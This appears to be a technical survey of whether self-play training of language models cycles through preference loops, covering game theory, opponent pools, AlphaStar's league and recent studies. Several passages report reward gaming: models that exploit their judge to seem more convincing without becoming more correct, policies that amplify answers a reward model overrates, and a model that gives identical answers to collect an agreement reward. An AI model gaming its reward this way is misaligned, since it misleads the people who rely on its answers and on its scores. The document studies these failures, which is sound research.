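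Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The leader chooses A and the follower replies with C, whereas the minimax winner mixes A, B and C in proportions of 40%, 20% and 40%. The leader's choice is stable, but its exploitability is 0.1, so this approach has a different goal from finding the minimax winner.

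The follower is more useful when a person can ask for another answer. With three equally large groups, a person who draws three answers from the even mixture has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite. A person who starts with the leader's answer and asks the follower to improve it twice sees all three answers, because the improvements follow the loop.

Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with both approaches. The leader was roughly even with a Nash-MD model, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower won 59.4% against the Nash-MD model, though it had a first draft to improve on. The judge used in training also scored these comparisons, so the results show success by that judge's standards.

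In a larger test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the follower's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the leader and 8.8% for the starting model. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, the follower scored 61.9% and the starting model 67.5%. Most of this drop comes from the follower's task of revising an answer, not from training, since the starting model scored only 59.9% when given the same task. The method's convergence guarantee again covers average policies, and Pásztor and colleagues leave convergence of the latest policies as an open problem.

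Developers can also leave the model unchanged and find the equilibrium separately for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw up to 64 answers from a model, have a preference model compare every pair, and calculate the minimax winner among them. One of their two algorithms returns an average over many rounds of play. This average takes almost no storage, because it is a set of weights on the answers instead of a collection of old models. On 100 summarisation prompts, the expected win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the same as for a version of the model trained with DPO. But 64 answers require 2,016 comparisons per prompt, and the method can choose only from answers the model writes.

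Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, object to the equilibrium as a goal. If A and B are the only possible answers and 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium is to answer A every time. Someone who prefers B can ask for ten answers and get A ten times. They prove that a suitably varied policy can do better when people choose among k samples. At least one sample then matches or beats any single rival answer with a probability of at least k/(k+1), which is two thirds for two samples and 91% for ten. An algorithm that makes the latest model settle exactly on the two-player equilibrium can't guarantee this, because the equilibrium may be to give the same answer every time.

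## Does a more varied set of opponents prevent cycling?

Besides changing how a model learns from its opponent, developers can change which opponents it faces. In rock, paper, scissors, moving from rock to paper pays off only because the previous version plays rock. Suppose the opponent is instead a random draw from a pool of saved versions, in which the shares of rock, paper and scissors players are r, p and s. If a draw counts as half a win, paper's win rate is

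1/2 + (r − s)/2.

If a tie counts as half a win, a paper player's win rate is 100% against a pool of rock players and 55% against a pool of four rock, three paper and three scissors players. Against equal numbers of each, every style has a 50% win rate, so a player gains nothing by switching.

However, a player that trains against a balanced pool can still be exploitable. Always playing rock also wins half the time against such a pool, but it loses to paper every time. The safe strategy is to pick a member of the pool at random, which is again the average policy of fictitious play.

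Old opponents can even make a gradual update less stable. In the loop where each answer beats the next 70% of the time, with an unanchored update and a step size of 1, a small deviation from balance grows by 0.7% a round when the policy plays only its current self. It grows by 1.3% with an even mix of the current and previous policies, and by almost 4% with an even mix of the last ten. Older opponents reflect where the policy used to be, so its response to them comes too late and pushes it further from balance.

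If each new version instead restarts from the same balanced reference policy and trains against all earlier versions equally, the deviation eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, whatever the step size. When versions restart this way but train only against the latest one, training becomes unstable at step sizes above 8.7. All these figures come from the linear approximation used earlier, so they hold only near balance.

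### Building a pool step by step

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a general method called policy-space response oracles. An "oracle" is a training procedure that finds an approximate best response.

1. The trainer starts with a small pool, such as a single policy that moves at random.
2. The policies in the pool play one another, and the trainer records the average results in a payoff table.
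3. A solver uses the table to set the probability of meeting each member of the pool.
4. A new policy trains against opponents drawn with those probabilities. It then joins the pool, and the trainer goes back to step 2.

The opponents don't change during step 4, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. If the solver always picks the newest member, each policy is a best response to the last, and the sequence cycles in rock, paper, scissors. If the solver gives every member equal probability, the method is fictitious play. If it uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, the method is double oracle.

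Double oracle works quickly in the earlier uneven version of rock, paper, scissors, with win rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. Suppose the pool starts with rock. The best response is paper, which joins the pool. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-member pool is to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors, which also joins. The pool now contains all three styles, so its equilibrium is also the equilibrium of the full game. No policy beats it, so training can stop after two additions.

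Lanctot and colleagues point out that rock, paper, scissors is also the worst case for this method, because the pool must include every option in the game. A language model has far too many possible answers to include them all, so the method is practical only if a few policies can represent the differences that matter.

Another drawback of relying on the equilibrium is that it may give many members of the pool a probability of zero, so new policies never train against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore spread part of the probability evenly over the whole pool. In a small poker game, exploitability was lowest when this share was 40%.

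They also measured how badly policies overfit to familiar opponents. In their game of laser tag, two players move through a maze and score by hitting each other with light beams. They trained several pairs of players in separate runs that differed only in random seed, then matched players from different runs. The table shows how much the players' combined score fell. The pool results come from a faster variant of the recipe that trains ten levels of policies in parallel, each against the levels below it.

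| Map | Players trained only with each other | Mixture from the pool | Highest-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

Training with a pool greatly reduced the loss on every map. The highest-level policy kept much of the benefit on its own, which is encouraging for a developer who can release only one model. On the last map, the mixture's loss was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten, so a large pool was unnecessary. But these results concern overfitting, which can happen in a game without loops. In two other games, which involved collecting apples or reaching a destination, players from different runs did about as well together as players from the same run.

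In poker, policy-space response oracles at first reduced exploitability faster than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play reached lower exploitability later in training. Policy-space response oracles produced policies that did better against weaker fixed opponents, perhaps because these policies had learned to recognise and exploit particular mistakes.

### Differences that change who wins

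A pool can be large without being varied in a useful way. Two checkpoints may write in quite different styles, but if they have the same win rates against every opponent, the second adds nothing. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called effective diversity:

d = Σ p_i · p_j · max(φ(i, j), 0).

Here p_i is the probability of policy i in the pool's equilibrium, and φ(i, j) is policy i's margin over policy j. The sum runs over all pairs and counts only positive margins, so it measures how strongly the pool's best members beat one another.

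With win rates measured relative to one half, ordinary rock, paper, scissors has an effective diversity of 0.167, and the 70% loop has 0.067. Adding a second scissors player to either game doesn't change its effective diversity, because the two copies split the probability that the single scissors player had. In the earlier sky example, the equilibrium always gives answer A, so effective diversity is zero however many worse answers the pool contains.

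Balduzzi and colleagues turn this measure into a training method, the rectified Nash response. For each policy with positive probability in the equilibrium, it trains a copy against the opponents that the policy already beats or draws with. The copy gets better at what the original was good at. In the disc game, training policies on their weaknesses instead makes them more alike, so the pool covers fewer strategies. For example, rock starts to resemble scissors when it trains against paper.

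In the disc game, training on weaknesses moves players towards the equilibrium at the centre, which may be acceptable if the goal is one safe policy. The rectified method moves them outwards, which makes the pool better at exploiting others but each member easier to exploit. It can also produce a large collection of specialists, each with tricks that work against only one opponent.

The researchers tested these ideas in Colonel Blotto, the game described earlier in which each player divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Loops are easy to find. For example, (4, 4, 2) beats (3, 3, 4), which beats (5, 2, 3), which beats (4, 4, 2).

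The rectified method produced the strongest pool in Blotto and in a smoother allocation game, over a wide range of training budgets. Responding to the equilibrium worked about as well as responding to the pool's plain average, so choosing opponents by equilibrium had no clear benefit on its own. The budgets left out the games needed to fill the payoff table, and the number of those games grows with the square of the pool's size.

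In Blotto, self-play that kept all its versions slightly outperformed the equilibrium and plain-average methods. Much of a pool's advantage in that game therefore came from keeping old policies, not from how those two methods chose opponents.

### How many opponents a game needs

In some games one opponent is enough to prevent cycling, while in others no number is enough. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, explain this by picturing all the strategies in a game arranged by strength, with the best at the top. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength form loops. They argue that in games people enjoy, the shape resembles a spinning top, with few ways to play extremely well or extremely badly and many mediocre styles that beat one another in circles.

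The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player has a number and encodes it in the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Each player then looks up the two numbers in a table that assigns a winner, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long loop. Nobody would train a program to play like this, so the proof is compatible with AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress.

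To work out how large a pool must be, the researchers consider a simplified game made of layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and loops occur only within layers. At each step, the trainer replaces one member of the pool with a strategy that beats all the current members. If the pool contains an entire layer, the new strategy must come from a higher layer. Training therefore reaches the top if the pool is at least as large as the layer its best member has reached. If that member is still below the widest layer, the pool must be as large as the widest layer.

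A smaller pool of opponents is sometimes enough to prevent cycling. Suppose a game adds a fourth option that beats rock, paper and scissors. A model that trains against one opponent at a time can cycle through the original three without finding the fourth. If the pool contains rock and paper, only the fourth option beats both.

Most training maximises the average result against the pool, which doesn't require beating every opponent in it. In rock-paper-scissors, paper has a winning average against a pool of rock and paper, because it beats rock and draws with itself. If paper then replaces rock, the pool contains only paper, and the next addition may be scissors. A good average score against old opponents therefore doesn't rule out a cycle, so the trainer has to check each opponent separately.

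Czarnecki and colleagues tested the effect of pool size in nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they sampled about 1,000 players of different strengths, some of which tried to lose, and tabulated their results against each other. A simple learner began with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled in every game. When the pool was larger than a critical size, the learner reached the best players in almost every experiment.

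In an artificial game with a perfect ranking, a pool of one was enough to prevent cycling, but in another artificial game, the disc game, no pool size prevented it. The critical pool size varies from game to game, and a developer can't calculate it without examining all the strategies.

According to this account, a learner that starts strong needs fewer opponents because it begins above the widest part of the spinning top. Pretraining on human text may give language models such a start. But cycles may not shrink among the best language model answers as they do among the best Go strategies. If Ann, Ben and Cara's combined preferences form a loop over three equally accurate answers, that loop is among the best answers. A larger pool could then help a developer find a good mixture of answers, but no single answer would beat the rest.

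### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system built around varied opponents is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Players choose one of three races, each with its own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training AlphaStar in a league of agents with different roles. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) summarises who trained against whom.

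| Type of agent | Opponents in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players in the league | To become strong against everyone |
| Main exploiter | Main agents | To find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All past players in the league | To find weaknesses shared across the league |

All three types started from agents trained on human games. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent. When an exploiter added a copy, the trainer could reset the exploiter to its starting point. Resetting let it look for a new weakness instead of refining an attack that the main agents had already learned to stop.

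Exploiters address blind spots that training against old checkpoints can't fix because every version shares them. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks is an example. AlphaStar's league trained exploiters to find such weaknesses, and the main agents then had to play against those exploiters.

The league also gave priority to past players that an agent often failed to beat. Suppose, for example, that the trainer gives each past player a weight of (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against it. If an agent beats three old players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it will meet them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. The agent rarely plays opponents it beats reliably, but if it starts losing to one of them, it will soon play that opponent more often again.

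Difficult opponents alone would not stop a cycle. With this rule and one old player of each style, an agent that plays scissors meets rock in 80% of its games and scissors in the rest, so its best response is paper. It then meets mostly scissors and switches to rock, then meets mostly paper and switches back to scissors, completing the cycle in the opposite direction. The main agents also play against themselves and a broad range of past players, which reduces this risk.

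DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server. This shows that league training can produce very strong play in a complicated game, but it doesn't separate the league's contribution from those of the human games, the neural network and the reinforcement learning algorithm.

*Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed 888 agents from the final league and grouped them by their results. Specialised exploiters formed most of one group. Main agents and league exploiters made up two others, and the main agents were generally stronger. An exploiter can therefore be a useful opponent without being a strong player overall.

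A league protects its main agents only against attacks that its exploiters find, and AlphaStar's exploiters still missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later system that gives each exploiter a particular goal. These exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at finding flaws in the main agent and in the league as a whole.

### Evidence from language models

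Tests with language models have used much simpler pools of opponents. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, studied SPIN, an imitation method that always treats the dataset's answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. According to its published description, SPIN takes the losing answers only from the model's previous version, but Alami and colleagues found that the released code takes half of them from the version before that.

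They tested whether this matters on gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. In both runs, the reference policy blended the previous version with the original model, with a weight of 0.95 on the previous version. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Iteration | Average, last version only | Average, last two versions | GSM8K, last version only | GSM8K, last two versions |
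|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46.63 | 46.65 | 18.20 | 19.33 |
| Second | 46.57 | 47.19 | 17.66 | 20.39 |
| Third | 46.69 | 47.60 | 18.12 | 21.23 |

Using two versions gave an average lead of 0.91 points by the third iteration, with more than half of it coming from GSM8K. In the first iteration there were no earlier versions to mix, so both runs followed the same procedure, with the original model as the opponent. Their GSM8K scores still differed by 1.13 points. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the final GSM8K gap of 3.11 points, and the researchers don't report repeated runs.

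Even a reliable gain here would be little evidence about cyclic preferences, because SPIN has no judge. SPIN's main risk is overshooting, and mixing in an older version doesn't remove that risk. Near the target, with exact updates and the previous version as the reference, training is stable up to a step size of 2 whether the losing answers come from one version or two.

Alami and colleagues also drew losing answers equally from all previous versions, as in fictitious play. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, this slightly raised scores for writing, humanities and science but slightly lowered them for reasoning. The gains were larger with the ordinary SPIN reference. These results are promising, but over three iterations the full history contains at most one more version than the two-version pool.

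Tsai and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed old training data from Direct Nash Optimization. Their normal procedure adds pairs of answers from earlier rounds to each new round's data, using up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before. The run without old pairs started from a model already trained on example answers, so the table compares it with a run of the normal procedure from the same starting point. Both runs used Llama 3.1 8B.

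| Measure after three rounds | With earlier pairs | Without earlier pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | 44.9% | 35.0% |
| Raw win rate against GPT-4o | 45.1% | 41.6% |
| Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-0613 | 69.0% | 50.1% |
| Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| Average length in characters | 4,342 | 2,489 |

The length-controlled figures suggest that old data matters a great deal, but the raw win rates fell by only 3.5 and 1.9 points. With 805 test prompts, the 3.5-point drop has a standard error of about 2.5 points if we treat the two evaluations as independent. Most of the apparent effect therefore depends on the length correction. These were again single runs, and removing old pairs also reduced the amount of training data.

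Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model trained without old pairs may return to habits that earlier rounds had penalised. That would be forgetting rather than cycling. A model can forget how to solve equations while it learns to write politely, even if the judge ranks answers consistently. Replaying old examples would help with this because the model keeps training on them. In a preference loop, however, the judge rewards the model for abandoning its old answers.

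Forgetting, or having less data, is the more likely explanation here, since GPT-4o's grades couldn't form a loop. Replaying a saved pair also differs from playing an old opponent, because the saved verdict records only which of two old answers was better, not whether the new model's answers beat either of them.

More direct evidence on cycling comes from Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and each is written to crash the others. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write these programs. In each round, the model proposed changes to existing programs, and an evolutionary search kept the programs that performed well. The best one became that round's champion. Later programs competed against between one and ten of the most recent champions.

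The researchers counted cycles in which champion A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Across 96 starting programs, using ten past champions as opponents instead of one reduced the total number of cycles by 77%. Kumar and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research, including AlphaStar. The selection rule also makes this result expected, because a program that must do well against ten past champions is less likely to lose to an old one, and every three-way cycle includes an older champion that beats a newer one.

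Fewer cycles did not clearly mean better programs. The champions also played 317 human-written programs that they had not faced in training. The share that they beat or tied rose over the rounds for every pool size, even when each round used only the latest champion. A sequence of champions can therefore contain many cycles and still improve overall, as expected in a game with both a ranking and a cyclic part.

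The search evolved programs and never changed GPT-4.1 mini's weights. This avoids one cause of forgetting, since a saved program doesn't lose its abilities when the search produces another. The 77% reduction may therefore not carry over to a neural network that must store all its skills in the same weights.

### What extra opponents cost

Training against weak opponents is wasteful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small improvement changes the win rate in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the current win rate. This product is 0.25 in an even contest but only about 0.01 when the learner already wins 99% of the time, so the learner gets about 1/25 as much signal from the weaker opponent. This fits the earlier results for humanoid wrestlers, though not those for ants.

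Drawing opponents from a pool needn't increase the number of answers that the trainer generates. In the third iteration, Alami and colleagues could divide the same number of losing answers among all earlier versions. But the trainer must load each of those versions to answer the new prompts. Adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged, make this much less demanding because they usually take up a small fraction of the space of a full model. Alami and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both trained with adapters.

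Judging checkpoints against each other can take more resources than storing them. A pool of 20 checkpoints has 190 pairs. Comparing each pair on 500 prompts, in both orders to cancel position bias, takes 190,000 verdicts, and each new checkpoint adds at least 20,000. Fictitious play doesn't need the payoff table, and in Blotto it did about as well as responding to the equilibrium. Exploiters take even more resources, because each one is a separate training run whose result the developer will never release.

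## Has cycling been seen in language models trained by self-play?

No published study appears to show a language model cycling through a preference loop during self-play training. Researchers have seen models get worse after a few rounds, return to old questions, and pick up habits that work only against their own copies. These problems have other causes but can look like cycling on a chart of scores, and few experiments include the comparisons needed to distinguish them from cycling.

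### What a convincing test would look like

The most direct test for cycling is a round-robin, in which the researcher saves the model after every round of training and has each checkpoint compete with every other one under the same judge or set of rules. If the model improves steadily, each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones. If it cycles, the newest checkpoint beats recent ones but loses to some older ones.

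This pattern can appear only if the run is long enough. Near balance in the three-answer loop, one policy's margin over another is proportional to the sine of the angle between them, as in the disc game. A version therefore beats versions less than half a lap behind it and loses to those between half a lap and a full lap behind. In the earlier example, a lap takes 55 rounds, so no checkpoint loses to an older one until about round 28. A run of three rounds gives four checkpoints, including the starting model, and these can contain a loop only if the policy turns by more than 60 degrees per round.

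Some loops will appear by chance, as with judges' verdicts. Ten equally good checkpoints contain 120 sets of three, and about 30 of these would look cyclic even if the model had just stopped improving. Researchers should allow for chance when counting loops, and replay the matches in any loop that stands out.

*ShuttleArena* (2026) includes such a table, but for simulated badminton players rather than language models. Each saved player played 200 rallies against each opponent in a fixed pool. Later players usually beat earlier ones, and *ShuttleArena* attributes the exceptions to different tactical styles. With 200 rallies, chance alone can move a win rate by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so small exceptions may be due to chance.

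A round-robin can't reveal a weakness that all the checkpoints share, so the test should also include opponents that the model never trained against. In very small games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does this for games defined by a table of payoffs. This calculation isn't possible for open-ended answers because nobody can list every alternative.

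### Why a rising score can hide a cycle

In their 1995 paper *Tracking the Red Queen*, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller described why progress is hard to measure in simulated pursuers and evaders that evolve together. Because both sides change, a score against the current opponent can stay flat while both improve, or rise while neither makes lasting progress. They suggested testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors.

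Elo ratings can hide a loop in two ways. Ratings based only on matches between neighbouring versions can rise forever, as in the earlier rock, paper, scissors example. A full round-robin can also hide the loop, because three styles that each beat the next in 67% of matches all get the same rating. Those ratings predict a 50% win rate in every match, so the loop shows only when the predictions are compared with the actual win rates of 67% and 33%.

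*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) comes close to the right design for detecting cycling. Every model debated every other model, but the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which can't show whether the tournament contained a loop. They also had each model debate a copy of itself and measured how often the judge reached the correct answer. This is a useful check on whether models that won more debates also helped the judge find the truth.

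Some newer diagnostics still compare only neighbouring rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes learnable information gain, a measure that scores each round of self-training against the previous one. This may help detect when a model has stopped learning from its own data, but it can't detect a return to where the model was five rounds ago.

### Telling cycling from other kinds of decline

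*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists three characteristic failures of self-trained models: loops in which a model confirms its own mistakes, degradation from training on its own output, and loss of variety. Scores can also rise and fall when there is no opponent. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. The success rate typically peaked within tens of training steps and then fell, sometimes to almost zero. In one small pilot, a Gemma model peaked at 32.8% and ended at 0%.

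The table shows what each problem would usually look like.

| Problem | Newest model against much older ones, under the training judge | Outside judge or known answers | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Loses to some of them | Scores may rise and fall | Old styles of answer return |
| Forgetting | Loses on some kinds of prompt | Scores fall for the lost skills | Practising old examples helps |
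| Entropy collapse | Often still wins | Scores may hold up for single answers | Repeated answers to a prompt become alike |
| Exploiting the judge | Wins | Scores fall | Answers share a feature the judge overrates |

Forgetting is the hardest to separate from cycling, because it can produce a loop in a round-robin even when the judge's preferences contain none. Suppose a model has room for only some of its skills, and its three versions rank as follows on three equally common types of prompt:

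| Type of prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| Coding | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Writing | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

Version 2 beats version 1 on two of three prompt types, version 3 beats version 2 on two, and version 1 beats version 3 on two. This is the same pattern as Ann, Ben and Cara's votes, with prompt types in place of people. But the judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently, so a model that kept all its skills could beat all three versions. Reporting the results separately for each prompt type would reveal this.

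A model that exploits its judge keeps winning under that judge while its answers get worse by other standards, as happened with PairRM in the comparison of SPPO, DPO and IPO. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests for this in models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers train the models on questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a judge that is not given the correct answers, and then test them on 1,319 separate problems whose answers are known. Self-play made the answers more convincing to the judge but no more correct.

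Exploitation is harder to detect when the judge also changes. Developers often retrain a reward model on answers from the latest policy, hoping to correct the reward model's mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how retraining can instead reinforce them. The policy learns to produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then dominate the data for the next reward model.

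The standard update treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive the reward that a policy would pursue if it took retraining into account:

effective reward(y) = r(y) + s(y),

where r(y) is the current reward and s(y) is the effect that giving answer y more weight in retraining would have on the policy's average reward. If retraining would expose y as overrated, s(y) tends to be negative, and the policy has less reason to produce it. A practical version estimates this correction from the last two reward models. If an answer's reward fell from 4 to 3 in the latest retraining, for example, it was probably too high, so the trainer subtracts a further penalty.

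In a simulation where the researchers knew the true quality of every action, the standard policy approached the best action and then drifted away from it, while the corrected policy reached it. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations and compared the resulting models on 817 questions. The model trained with the practical correction won 242 comparisons against the standard model, lost 201 and tied 374. This is a modest advantage, and it doesn't show that the standard model had been getting worse, because the models were compared only at the end of training.

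The simulated policy moved away from the optimum and did not return, so it did not cycle. But a changing judge could in principle also make a policy swing back and forth. One reward model might overrate long answers and the next might overcorrect, even though neither has cyclic preferences, because each gives every answer a single score. A test for cyclic preferences should therefore use one frozen judge for all checkpoints.

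### Questions that keep coming back

The closest thing to a report of cycling in a language model comes from R-Zero, one of the systems in which a model invents its own problems. R-Zero trains two copies of a base model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − a penalty for repetition.

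The first term is highest when half the answers agree, which suggests that the question is at the edge of the Solver's ability. The term is 0.5 if five answers in ten agree and 0.1 if nine in ten agree. The Solver then trains on the questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds. They used GPT-4o to check whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds, and the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven maths tests fell from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 after round 5, almost back to the base model's 42.6. An 8-billion-parameter model declined less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed above its starting score of 49.2.

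R-Zero's penalty missed the repeats for two reasons. It compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can reuse last round's questions without being penalized. It also measures overlap in wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both need the same equations.

R-Diverse addresses both problems. It keeps a memory of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the skills that questions require, it has another model turn each question into a short program and measures how similar the programs are. It also makes old questions 30% of the Solver's training data. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the 4-billion-parameter model improved in every round. Li and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

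| Version of R-Diverse, 4-billion-parameter model | Maths average |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 52.59 |
| Without the whole memory component | 49.62 |
| Without penalties for resembling past questions | 49.88 |
| Without practice on old questions | 51.18 |
| Without comparing questions by skill | 50.50 |

The memory helped most, more by discouraging repeated questions than by providing old ones for practice. Removing any single part still left the score well above R-Zero's 42.9. If all these scores come from round 5, the parts overlap in their effects, and each reduced version prevents most of the decline.

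Li and colleagues' measure shows that questions recur, which they call "cross-iteration mode cycling". It doesn't show the kind of cycle that cyclic preferences cause, in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A Challenger stuck on one kind of question would also produce many repeats. Checking which rounds the repeated questions came from would distinguish the two, because a stuck Challenger's questions resemble those of the previous round, while a cycling Challenger's questions resemble those of an older round more closely. The store of past questions also grows every round, so even an unchanged Challenger's questions would have more matches over time.

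Repetition may not be the main cause of the falling maths scores either. The Solver learns from its own majority answers, some of which are wrong. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a self-training method that also uses a model's own answers as labels. A 7-billion-parameter model's maths average rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds either improved it little or lowered it. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors in the labels had built up.

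One experiment on R-Diverse comes close to the round-robin needed to test for cycling. The researchers gave every version of the Solver 200 questions from each round's Challenger and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The table shows the percentage each version answered correctly.

| Questions from | Base | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
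| Round 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

The table shows no sign of cycling. The last Solver had the best score on three sets and was within 1.5 points of the best on the other two, well within the margin of error for 200 questions. The table also shows why results against the current opponent reveal little about progress. Each Challenger wrote its questions for the Solver from the round before, and those Solvers scored between 47.0% and 50.5%, with no upward trend, although the Solver was improving throughout. The same table for R-Zero would be more informative, because R-Zero is the system whose scores fell.

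### Which tasks enter training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a similar loop in which one 4-billion-parameter model both writes Python programs and predicts what they print. They varied the filter on programs and the reward for predictions. The filter admitted either only programs that ran successfully and printed the same result twice, or anything with the right format. The reward was based either on whether a prediction matched the program's real output, or on the share of the model's 16 predictions that agreed with it. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny invented programming language where every valid program has exactly one result.

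| Filter | Reward for answers | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | About 14% | About 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Real output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, training was stable even when the reward did not depend on correctness. Without it, accuracy in Python fell to almost zero under every reward. When the reward was based on agreement, the model learned to give the same answer 16 times, whether or not it was right. When the reward was based on the real output, the model filled its training data with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no reliable right answer to learn. Output could not vary this way in the invented language, and training on real outputs did no great harm there.

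This collapse ends in a fixed state. Once all 16 answers agree, they all get the same reward, and the training method has nothing left to learn from because it learns from differences within the group. A cycling model would keep changing and would at some point return to its earlier behaviour.

The researchers also let through a fixed share of the programs that the filter would have rejected. With agreement as the reward, a 5% leak barely changed final accuracy, which was 66.8% with the leak and 67.4% without it. But on the training tasks, the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. With a 40% leak, accuracy on new output-prediction tasks fell to 0.4%, but a developer tracking only the average over a broader set of tasks would have missed this because that average was still slightly above its starting level.

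Models can also stall when the filter is strict. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposed programs qualified for the training data, so the model had little new to learn from. Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside instead of loosening the filter.

### A habit that works only against a copy

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items. The players talk, then privately submit the items they want. If the two lists don't add up to the full set, both get nothing.

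If one player gets items worth X to it and the other gets items worth Y to it, the first player's reward is X + λY. When λ is 1, the players cooperate. When it is 0, each is rewarded only for its own items, and when it is −1, the game is strictly competitive. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and trained on the dialogues with above-average rewards. For the competitive version, the researchers also kept games that ended in agreement with a score of zero, because positive scores were rare.

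Within ten rounds, the average self-play score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the game where each player's score counted only its own items. Scores with human partners also rose, from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative game and from 0.8 to 4.9 in the other. Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and complete a deal, not from better bargaining.

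In the strictly competitive game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the average self-play score is always zero and cannot show improvement. Each round's model therefore played 100 games against GPT-4, and these showed no significant improvement. The model did reach agreement with itself more often, but in early tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

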